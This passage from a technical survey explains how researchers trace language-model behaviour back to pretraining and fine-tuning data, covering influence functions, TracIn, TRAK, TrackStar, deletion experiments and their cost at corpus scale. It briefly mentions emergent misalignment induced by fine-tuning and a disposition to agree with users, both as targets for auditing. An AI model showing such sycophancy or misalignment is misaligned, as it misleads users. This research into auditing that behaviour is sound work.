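Here $K$ is the number of steps in a segment, $\bar H$ is its average Hessian and $\bar g_1$ is the document's average gradient during pretraining. The expression omits a factor of one over the number of pretraining texts, to match the earlier formulas. Everything after the first exponential describes the document's effect on the base model. It resembles $H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla L$, except that it accounts for pretraining stopping before convergence. The first exponential describes what remains of that effect after fine-tuning, so it replaces $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$. A mid-training stage would multiply the first exponential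 by another one.

For a single parameter, fine-tuning keeps a share of $e^{-\eta Kh}$. The penalty roughly approximates this share if $\alpha = 1/(\eta K)$. Bae and colleagues use the same approximation to explain why damping works in the single-stage formula. The next table compares the two for $\eta K = 4$, or $\alpha = 0.25$.

| Fine-tuning curvature $h$ | Share kept under the penalty | Share kept along the training path |
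|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | Practically 0 |

The two methods agree on directions that the fine-tuning data barely constrain, but the penalty overstates how much survives in the others. The comparison also ties $\alpha$ to the fine-tuning run, since $\alpha$ should shrink as the run gets longer or the learning rate gets higher. The $10^{-4}$ that Bao and colleagues used would correspond to $\eta K = 10{,}000$, such as a million steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Most language models are trained with optimisers that rescale each parameter's step, so this conversion is only suggestive, but it is still a reason to derive $\alpha$ from the training run instead of choosing a convenient value.

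Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicts the effects of retraining better than earlier methods do, particularly for models that haven't converged or that trained in several stages. The largest model they tested was a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2. SOURCE takes as much computation as running an ordinary EK-FAC influence calculation once per checkpoint, and they used six checkpoints. Bao and colleagues wanted to compare their method with SOURCE but couldn't obtain an implementation.

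### Errors along the path

Following the training path introduces errors too. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured them against a specific counterfactual, in which a training run was replayed with one example left out of a single update. The largest avoidable error arose because existing methods assumed plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's step. The paper derives a version that follows AdamW's actual updates.

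| Model and training data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, assuming SGD | Rank correlation, following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even with the right optimiser, the correlations for Llama, a model with about a billion parameters, were low unless the learning rate was tiny. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the steps after the removed example. In small image classifiers, the method ranked examples almost perfectly when they were used just before the end of training, and much less well when they were used early on.

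This is discouraging for work on pretraining data. Most pretraining documents are used long before pretraining ends, and fine-tuning adds further steps. Both language models in the table had finished pretraining before the experiment began, so the correlations apply only to examples from the later stage. A score that covered all of pretraining would accumulate error over many more steps. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate, though, which should make its part of the training path easier to follow.

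Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. In image classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If it worked as well on language models, an auditor could use it to set aside the least reliable scores.

Their analysis covers only methods that use a first-order approximation. They leave others for future work, including MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom proposed in 2025. They also leave open whether the same error patterns appear in larger models and in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from rewards for them. Reinforcement learning poses a further problem for any two-stage formula, because changing the base model would also change the answers it generates, and therefore the data it trains on in the second stage. The derivation with the penalty keeps the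 fine-tuning loss fixed while the base model changes, so it would miss this part of a pretraining document's effect.

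## Tracing reasoning answers to pretraining documents

Bao and colleagues applied their two-stage score to models of up to about 3 billion parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues analysed models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters by assuming that fine-tuning leaves a document's effect intact. To find out whether a model that solves a maths problem retrieves an answer it has seen or applies a method it has learned, they compared the documents that influenced its reasoning with those that influenced its answers to factual questions.

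### Base documents, fine-tuned answers

Both models belong to the Command R series from Cohere, an AI company. Each answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of two types that it could solve at least 80% of the time. One type, given to both models, was calculating the slope of a line through two points. The other was two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91, for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, drawn evenly from across pretraining.

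The fine-tuned models wrote the answers and supplied the query gradients. The document gradients and the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian came from the base models. In the notation of the two-stage formula, the score is

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta_f)^\top H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_p).$$

Ruis and colleagues treat the factor $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$, which describes what survives fine-tuning, as the identity matrix. They defend this assumption by citing evidence that fine-tuning mostly enhances abilities the base model already has. If the fine-tuning set contained many worked maths problems, the assumption would be least accurate for the reasoning questions.

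Long answers contain more to predict, so the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A score of 0.01 means that one more copy of the document would raise the answer's log-probability by 1% of the answer's information content.

### Answers and methods

For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the reasoning questions. For the larger of the two models studied, they found the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh gave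 the answer, and the first was a list of trivia questions that included this one.

The answers to the reasoning questions might have been missing from the sample, so the researchers also looked further down the rankings. For the smaller model, they found 43 documents that contained the result of a reasoning step, and 9 of these ranked in the top 0.02%. Of 73 documents that answered a factual question, 35 ranked that high. The share is lower for reasoning, but a random ranking would put only one in 5,000 documents in the top 0.02%. Documents with intermediate results therefore seem to matter, perhaps because a page that contains 5 − 3 = 2 is usually a page of worked arithmetic.

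One such page, a worksheet on the order of operations, was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contained a step from one of those questions, but it presumably influenced the others by showing how to work through brackets, multiplication and addition in turn. Ruis and colleagues call this kind of information about how to reach a solution procedural knowledge, whether a document describes the method in general or applies it to other numbers.

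The slope questions are the clearest examples. One influential document was a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points, divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$, and returns the equation of the line. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. These documents often share words such as "slope" and "points" with the questions, so a plain word search might have found many of them too.

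### Scores that rise and fall together

If a model applies the same method to different numbers, the same documents should help with each problem. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. For each question type, they then counted the pairs that correlated more strongly than any pairing of that type with an unrelated question.

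| Model and type of question | Pairs above the comparison level |
|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 7B, factual | 5 of 780 |
| 35B, factual | 0 of 780 |

For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. Ruis and colleagues take the correlations as evidence of procedural knowledge, except for linear equations, where they think superficial similarities explain most of the effect.

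Superficial similarity could explain more than that. If two queries have nearly parallel gradients, every document will score similarly on both, whatever made the gradients parallel. In one pair of slope questions with a correlation of 0.89, the questions and answers were identical apart from the numbers. Another pair used the same method and had the same result, −22, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was only 0.55. The two factual questions with the highest correlation, 0.63, were about the symbol for gold and the name of a housefly's larva. Both answers were short sentences that ended with a word in quotation marks.

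Ruis and colleagues included control questions to address this, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. For the smaller model, the scores for one such question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions, so a shared topic doesn't seem to be enough to make the scores correlate. But the answer to that question also lacks the long, nearly identical working in the answers to the real ones, so the control differs from them in both wording and reasoning.

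Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the effects of task and answer format for fine-tuning examples. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and a structured data format, and compared the gradients in eight open models. After a correction for noise, gradients for different tasks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same task in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero.

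Kim and colleagues note that research on pretraining documents concerns a different object, and they didn't apply an inverse Hessian. Still, the query gradients behind the slope correlations are also gradients of an answer given a prompt, so format could plausibly affect them in the same way. One could test this by having the model solve the same slope problems in prose, in code and in bare equations. If the correlations persisted across formats, the case for a shared method would be much stronger.

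### Thin credit

Individual documents mostly had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and this influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that, when reasoning, the models draw on a broader set of documents and rely less on each one.

High influence per nat is not a reliable sign of retrieval, because documents had more influence per nat on the control questions than on the reasoning questions. The control questions give the answer in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall a fact or calculate anything. Short, predictable answers contain very little information, and dividing by such a small number may inflate their scores.

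Influence was also slightly more concentrated for reasoning answers than for factual ones, although its total was lower, which fits poorly with the idea that reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. The highest scores follow a power law, as Grosse and colleagues had found. For questions that the larger model answered correctly, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts, so the 500th document has about 11% of the top document's influence on a reasoning answer and about 14% on a factual one.

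Ruis and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. The steeper curves could also be noise, because the top document for the slope question with the steepest curve was about a 1946 lunar eclipse, but they point out that noise should affect factual questions as well.

The sample may also have missed the documents that matter most. If the corpus contained a trillion tokens, a page that occurred once would have a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, so the models might still rely on a few rare documents for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues find this unlikely, since the top documents were clearly relevant and subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. The argument is convincing for tasks this simple but would be weaker for specialised mathematics, where relevant pages are scarce.

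If a skill does rest on many documents that show a method, no single document is its source. Each one would be redundant and deserve almost no marginal credit, so an auditor who moved from fine-tuning data to pretraining data would still face redundancy. Dispositions may be similar, because a habit such as agreeing with the user applies across many prompts, as a method does, but Ruis and colleagues didn't test any dispositions.

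A list of the most influential documents may apply to only one model. The two Command R models were trained on the same data, but their document scores had an average correlation of only 0.02 on the 36 questions they shared. Ruis and colleagues relate this to Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. But rankings may also differ between models of the same size. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored blocks of training text in small models that were learning arithmetic. When they changed only the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The types of text that ranked at the extremes stayed the same, which suggests that auditors should attribute skills to kinds of documents rather than to individual documents.

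### Code at both ends of the ranking

Code was the most prominent kind of document for reasoning questions. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, were 50 times as common near the top of the rankings as in the pretraining data for the smaller model, and 62 times as common for the larger one. Other code was about twice as common as in the pretraining data. For factual questions, Wikipedia pages were five to six times as common.

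Code was just as over-represented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely as among those that made them more likely, and it was also over-represented for the control questions, which involve no reasoning. Its over-representation therefore does not by itself show that code teaches models to reason. Code can apparently make this kind of text either much more or much less likely, and the rankings alone don't show whether the overall effect is good. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their small models. Worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks.

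A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues is evidence that pretraining on code helps. They pretrained one model with 86 million parameters on code and another on web text, then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the other solved 26. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefit from early training on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. "Procedural" here describes how the data are produced, not documents that explain a method.

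### TracIn and the removal experiments

To check that influence scores predict anything about accuracy, Ruis and colleagues deleted high-scoring examples from fine-tuning sets and retrained. They compared EK-FAC with TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced and that needs no Hessian. It starts from one step of gradient descent on a training text $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta_t$:

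$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

For a small step, the loss on the query $z_q$ falls by approximately

$$L(z_q,\theta_t) - L(z_q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

Adding this up over every step that used $z_m$ gives the text's influence. Developers rarely save the parameters at every step, so the practical version sums over a set $C$ of saved checkpoints:

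$$\text{TracIn}(z_m,z_q) = \sum_{c\in C} \eta_c\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_c)^\top \nabla L(z_m,\theta_c).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make TracIn's estimates less accurate. Unlike unrolled differentiation, TracIn also ignores how later training changes the effect of each earlier step. If later training erases 98% of an early change in some direction, TracIn still attributes the full change to the text.

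With a single checkpoint, TracIn reduces to a dot product of gradients. Ruis and colleagues used this version, so their comparison shows the value of the inverse Hessian but doesn't test TracIn at its best. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, scored its fine-tuning examples against 50 validation items, deleted the examples that scored as most helpful, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again with five random seeds. The table shows the results for the largest deletion in each experiment. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a higher value means the deletion did more damage.

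| Model and fine-tuning data | Examples deleted | Result after random deletion | After TracIn deletion | After EK-FAC deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 300 of 4,656 | Perplexity 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| Cohere 7B, DROP (reading questions, some with arithmetic) | 2,000 of 8,000 | Accuracy 57% | 43% | 38% |
| Cohere 7B, RACE (multiple-choice reading questions) | 2,500 of 10,000 | Accuracy 81% | 79% | 74% |

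Deleting the examples EK-FAC selected did more damage than deleting random ones in all three cases. Its advantage over TracIn was clear for perplexity but small for accuracy, at 5 percentage points, or two or three questions out of 50. The experiments show that scores computed from log-probabilities can identify examples that affect accuracy, which Ruis and colleagues believed nobody had shown before.

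EK-FAC did much worse in Rosser and Lee's experiments, where deleting the data it selected reduced emergent misalignment hardly more than deleting data at random. This may be because reading comprehension was measured on questions like those in the fine-tuning set, while emergent misalignment appears on prompts quite unlike the financial advice that causes it.

These results provide little evidence about whether the pretraining scores are accurate. Every experiment kept the base model fixed and computed both gradients on the same fine-tuned model, so none tested the assumption that a document's effect survives fine-tuning. The fine-tuning sets were small enough for a deletion to remove a quarter of the relevant data, and the 7-billion-parameter model made only one pass through them. Pretraining documents have far more near-duplicates in content, and most are used long before training ends.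 Ruis and colleagues would like to run similar tests on pretraining data but think they would take an extremely large amount of compute at 7 billion parameters.

### Later tests of the claim

Cohere's pretraining corpus is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the rankings, although Ruis and colleagues released their questions, the models' answers and some of the documents. Models with public training data allow more direct tests of whether worked examples teach a general method. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes replacing 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, with synthetic maths problems. The resulting model did much better on such problems than the ordinary version. It also solved problems more complex than any it had seen, including one that took 11 steps, so it can't have retrieved those solutions whole. The skill came from a small,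 identifiable batch of similar documents, even though no single document would have contributed much.

Lee and colleagues directly tested the effect of deleting training text. They trained a model with 152 million parameters from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. The training data included several two-step sequences of operations but never addition followed by multiplication, which they reserved for the test. When the model could solve 17 of 200 test problems, they continued training it without one kind of text at a time.

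| Text deleted | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

Removing the isolated facts reduced accuracy far less than removing the worked examples, as the procedural account predicts. But the worked examples were also the only text in the same format as the test. The word descriptions and code showed the same multi-step calculations, and a model that had learned a method independently of its format should have been able to use them, yet without the worked examples the model solved none of the problems. In a separate test, the arithmetic-trained models reached up to 99% accuracy in formats they had been trained on, but at most 2% when the same problems were in ordinary English. For models this small, "procedural knowledge" may be knowledge of a procedure in one particular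 notation.

Fine-tuning may also contribute more to reasoning than the rankings reflect. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning and reports that difficult maths examples improve code reasoning and easy coding examples improve maths reasoning. The pretraining scores are calculated as if fine-tuning changed nothing, so they would miss any ability the Command R models gained this way.

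## Scoring a whole pretraining corpus: TRAK, TrackStar and the cost

Ruis and colleagues scored about 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, and Grosse and colleagues at least 5 billion. Both were small samples, so they may have missed the documents that mattered most. Covering a whole corpus means computing a gradient for every document and, ideally, storing it, so that a new query doesn't require another pass through the text. But a full gradient has one entry for every parameter of the model, which makes it much larger than the document. TRAK and its successor TrackStar therefore compress the gradients with random projections.

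### TRAK, step by step

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from an accurate attribution method that trains many models on random subsets of the data. The method records each model's output on the query and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. The regression coefficients, called datamodels, are the scores. Fitting them well can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, while TRAK aims for similar accuracy with a handful.

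The first step treats the network as linear close to its final parameters $\theta^*$. For small changes in the parameters, the output $f$ on an example $z$ is approximately

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This is a linear model whose input features are the entries of the example's gradient. TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct answer as the output, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because this makes the usual training loss, $-\log p$, equal to $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the logistic regression loss. Statisticians have a good formula for how a logistic regression changes when you remove one training example.

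That regression still has as many features as the network has parameters. The second step multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to compress it to $k$ numbers, for instance from billions to a few thousand:

$$\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla f(z;\theta^*).$$

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the dot products of the compressed gradients very probably stay close to the original ones, apart from a constant factor. The regression depends on the gradients only through these dot products, so compressing them loses little.

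The third step applies the formula for logistic regression, without two terms that made little difference in practice:

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is the compressed gradient of one training example. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1-p_i$, which shrink the scores of examples that the model already predicts confidently. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian, so up to this point TRAK is an influence function computed on compressed gradients. With $k = 4{,}096$, this matrix has only 17 million entries and is small enough to invert directly.

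The fourth step averages over several models, because training runs differ by chance in ways that don't depend on the data. TRAK trains each model on a different random subset and averages the parts of the formula across the models. The subsets also help with redundancy. When two examples are duplicates, some models will have seen only one of them, and its effect can be measured in those models. A final step sets small scores to zero, which assumes that each output depends on relatively few examples.

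Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained image classifiers and a small retrained text classifier about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the compute.

Averaging over models takes little compute when a network trains in minutes, but for a language model, each additional model requires another pretraining run and another gradient pass over the corpus. Park and colleagues suggest using several checkpoints from a single run instead, but these share the same data and random seed. Without the averaging, TRAK loses its main protection against noise and redundancy, which may partly explain its poor results in Bao and colleagues' small comparison.

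### What TrackStar adds

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were able to score a whole corpus. They pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and then scored every passage for thousands of queries. Their method, TrackStar, uses a single model. It keeps TRAK's random projection and its matrix of compressed gradients, and adds several corrections:

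$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z_m, z_q) = \frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}.$$

$V$ comes from the optimiser, which keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the dot product. Dividing the gradients by $\sqrt V$ puts all parameters on a similar scale. This has to happen before the projection, because the projection mixes the parameters together.

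TrackStar applies the projection $P$ by multiplying the gradient by a thin random matrix on each side. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this leaves a 64 by 64 grid and takes about 524,000 random numbers, whereas an ordinary random projection to the same 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 69 billion entries. TrackStar does this separately for the attention and MLP weights in each of eight blocks of layers, so it keeps $16 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers per passage.

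A large corpus needs many projection dimensions to separate real matches from chance ones. Under a plain random projection to $k$ dimensions, two unrelated gradients have a similarity of around $1/\sqrt{k}$ by chance. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the highest chance similarity would be nearly six times that, or about 0.09 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.02 with 65,536. A passage with a true similarity of 0.05 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance matches at 4,096 dimensions but score well above them at 65,536. Chang and colleagues found that accuracy began to level off around 65,536 dimensions for their two smaller models but was still rising for the largest. They stopped there because the stored gradients already took up 87 terabytes.

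$R$ approximates the Hessian, with a twist. The queries came from templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", so their gradients had a lot in common, and passages that merely resembled the template ranked high for all of them. TrackStar therefore mixes two matrices,

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

one computed from the queries and one from the training passages. With $\lambda = 0.99$, this reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 directions that the queries share most strongly. An auditor tracing a disposition would have to be careful here. If all the queries are refusals, what they have in common is the refusal itself, and this correction would suppress it. Chang and colleagues note that any set of examples can define what to suppress, so one could use similar prompts with ordinary answers.

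The last correction divides each compressed gradient by its length (its norm). Otherwise, long passages with large gradients would rank high for every query. This makes the score a similarity between −1 and 1, so it no longer estimates how much the answer's probability would change. The scores can rank passages, but adding them up doesn't give shares of credit. Like Grosse and colleagues' scores, the ranking describes only the base model.

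### Facts, word search and one more training step

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts. They used another language model to check whether the top ten passages for each fact stated it, and this model was wrong about one time in eight. They also ran a causal test, which they call a tail-patch, in which they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model when each method searched all of C4. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1.

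| Method | Facts stated in a top-ten passage | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word search) | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 39.3% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without $R$ or normalisation | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |

BM25, which doesn't use the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much. The results were similar in a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences already known to state the fact.

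In that smaller search, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.001. It scored 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distracting sentences per query, as earlier studies had done, so a method that does well with a few hundred candidates can still fail on a corpus. They attribute its failure on the full set largely to the missing normalisation and to a factor of $1-p$ that TRAK applies once per passage instead of once per token.

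The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, though, because one training step changes the log-probability of the answer, to a first approximation, by the dot product of the query's gradient and the step, which is close to what TrackStar computes. The test also measures effects only on the finished model, and a passage that taught the model a fact early in pretraining might have no effect on it now. Beating BM25 on this test therefore shows that TrackStar can find text that would make an answer more likely, but not that the model learned the answer from that text.

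### A passage that supports an answer and one that causes it

For facts that appear in 100 to 1,000 of C4's passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top-ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name from the query or the answer. Some of the highest-ranked passages were only loosely related:

| Query and answer | Top-ranked passage |
|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A town called Gerlaw City and the man it was named after |
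| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | A genealogy entry for a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A biography that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in: Addis Ababa | A profile of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | An episode of a podcast about comics and Happy Gilmore |

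The podcast is probably noise. The other passages could plausibly help the model produce the answer without containing it. A model that has never learned where Alemayehu Shumye died can still guess the place from his Ethiopian first name, and text that links such names with Ethiopia makes that guess more likely. The right answer would then not come from any passage about his death.

When thousands of pages state a common fact, each one supports the answer but adds little beyond what the others contribute. The pages' gradients are also small by the end of training, since the model already predicts them well. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts, those with more than 10,000 occurrences, than for moderately common ones. Another reason is that some of these "facts" were badly formed, such as the country in which "City"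 is located.

They also traced 1,592 answers from the largest model that had been scored as wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, but many of these answers were actually right. For instance, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the dataset expected "comedian". Most of the other influential passages matched the query only in part, which suggests that the model was guessing. Someone trying to correct its mistakes by deleting false pages would often find none to delete.

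With larger models and more training, influential passages were more likely to state the fact. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models depend less on overlapping words, and both findings suggest that influence tracks meaning more closely as models improve. But the gap remained even at 8 billion parameters.

An auditor tracing a fact can at least compare the influential passages with those that state the answer. This check doesn't work for a disposition, such as a tendency to agree with the user, because no web page states it. A word search on a flattering answer would mostly return pages on whatever the user had asked about.

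### What a full pass costs

Training a language model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, 2 to make the predictions and 4 to compute the gradient. Computing gradients for the whole corpus therefore costs about as much as one epoch of training, meaning one pass through the data. For 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, this comes to

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.6\times10^{11}) \approx 7.7\times10^{21}$$

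operations. Chang and colleagues trained for two epochs, so scoring the corpus added about half as much again to the cost of training.

Storage is the harder problem. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, an uncompressed gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, for a passage of only a few kilobytes. Compressed to 65,536 numbers, it takes up about 131 kilobytes, so 100 million passages need about 13 terabytes, and all of C4 would need 48 terabytes. Chang and colleagues report 87 terabytes, which is about what C4 would need with 32-bit numbers.

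Current open models are trained on trillions of tokens, so the last column of the next table assumes 5 trillion tokens, with the same model size and passages that average about 440 tokens, as in C4. Both columns assume a GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for 2 dollars an hour.

| | C4, 160 billion tokens | Assumed corpus, 5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 365 million | 11.4 billion |
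| Operations for one gradient pass | $7.7\times10^{21}$ | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| GPU-hours | 5,300 | 167,000 |
| Rental cost | $11,000 | $330,000 |
| Storage, uncompressed at 16 bits | 5.8 exabytes | 180 exabytes |
| Storage, 65,536 numbers at 16 bits | 48 terabytes | 1.5 petabytes |

A measured speed gives similar numbers. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 7-billion-parameter model, using four H200 GPUs, and scored 83.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring C4 would take 43 days, or about 4,100 GPU-hours, and scoring 5 trillion tokens would take 3.7 years on the same four GPUs. This is a long extrapolation, because their test covered only 512 sequences.

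These sums are large for a university but small for a company that has already paid for pretraining. They would no longer be small if the company used TRAK's averaging with ten models, because it would have to pay for ten gradient passes instead of one and pretrain nine more models, each costing at least as much as a gradient pass.

Once the gradients are stored, comparing a new query with all 11.4 billion of them takes about $1.5\times10^{15}$ operations, or a few seconds on one GPU. Reading the 1.5 petabytes of gradients from disk would take far longer, so it is more efficient to process many queries together. The alternative is to fix the queries in advance, as Grosse and colleagues did, and keep only the scores. This needs hardly any storage, but every new set of queries requires another full pass over the data.

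Given Rosser and Lee's results, mid-training data might be a better place to start when tracing dispositions. Under the same assumptions, a gradient pass over OLMo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 2,900 GPU-hours and cost less than $6,000.

### Cheaper ways to search

Sampling is the simplest shortcut. A sample of ten million passages, the size of Grosse and colleagues' scan, would include fewer than one in a thousand of the assumed 11.4 billion. If a behaviour depends on 100,000 similar documents, the sample should contain nearly 90, enough to show what kind of text matters. If it depends on 1,000, the sample has a 42% chance of containing none. Sampling therefore suits behaviours that depend on a common kind of text, but could easily miss a small cluster of unusual pages.

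Searching only among passages similar to the query, by shared words or by embeddings, saves even more computation, but it can miss influential passages that don't resemble the query, such as the page about Gerlaw City for a question about Disneyland. On C4, the passages that BM25 ranked highest moved the model less than half as much as those TrackStar chose from the whole corpus.

Better compression reduces the resources needed for scoring without leaving out any documents. LoGra, a method from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), separately compresses the two vectors whose product is a token's gradient for a weight matrix, so it never has to form the full gradient. The result is equivalent to TrackStar's two-sided projection. The paper reports that LoGra is about as accurate as methods that need more computation. *GraSS* (2025) discards most of the gradient's entries before projecting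 the rest.

Liu and colleagues also store the gradient without loss by keeping the two lists of vectors. For a passage of 512 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the lists have 4.2 million entries, a quarter of the full gradient's 16.8 million. That is still far too large for a corpus. Any stronger compression adds noise, which hides weak influences first. This is a particular concern when a behaviour depends on many documents, each with a small effect.

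Another option is to compute the gradients on a small proxy model trained on the same data. Using a 154-million-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one would cut the pass over 5 trillion tokens from 167,000 GPU-hours to about 3,200. But the proxy has to show the behaviour being traced. Chang and colleagues' smallest model completed 16.3% of their factual prompts correctly and their largest 32.4%, so a proxy the size of the smallest would lack many of the facts to be traced. The rankings may not carry over either, since Ruis and colleagues found almost unrelated scores for the same documents in the two Command R models they compared. A proxy might still identify the right kinds of text, because the same kinds ranked at the extremes in all of Lee and colleagues' small models, but it can't be relied on to find the right documents.

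### What the 2026 libraries measured

Until recently, much of this required custom engineering. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library with the first public implementations of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. The library can either store compressed gradients or score passages as it streams them. It can also build a query for a behaviour that no single answer captures. The user samples several answers to a prompt, a judge model grades how strongly each shows the behaviour, and the library weights each answer's gradient by its grade relative to the others. This comes closer to measuring a disposition than scoring one fixed answer does.

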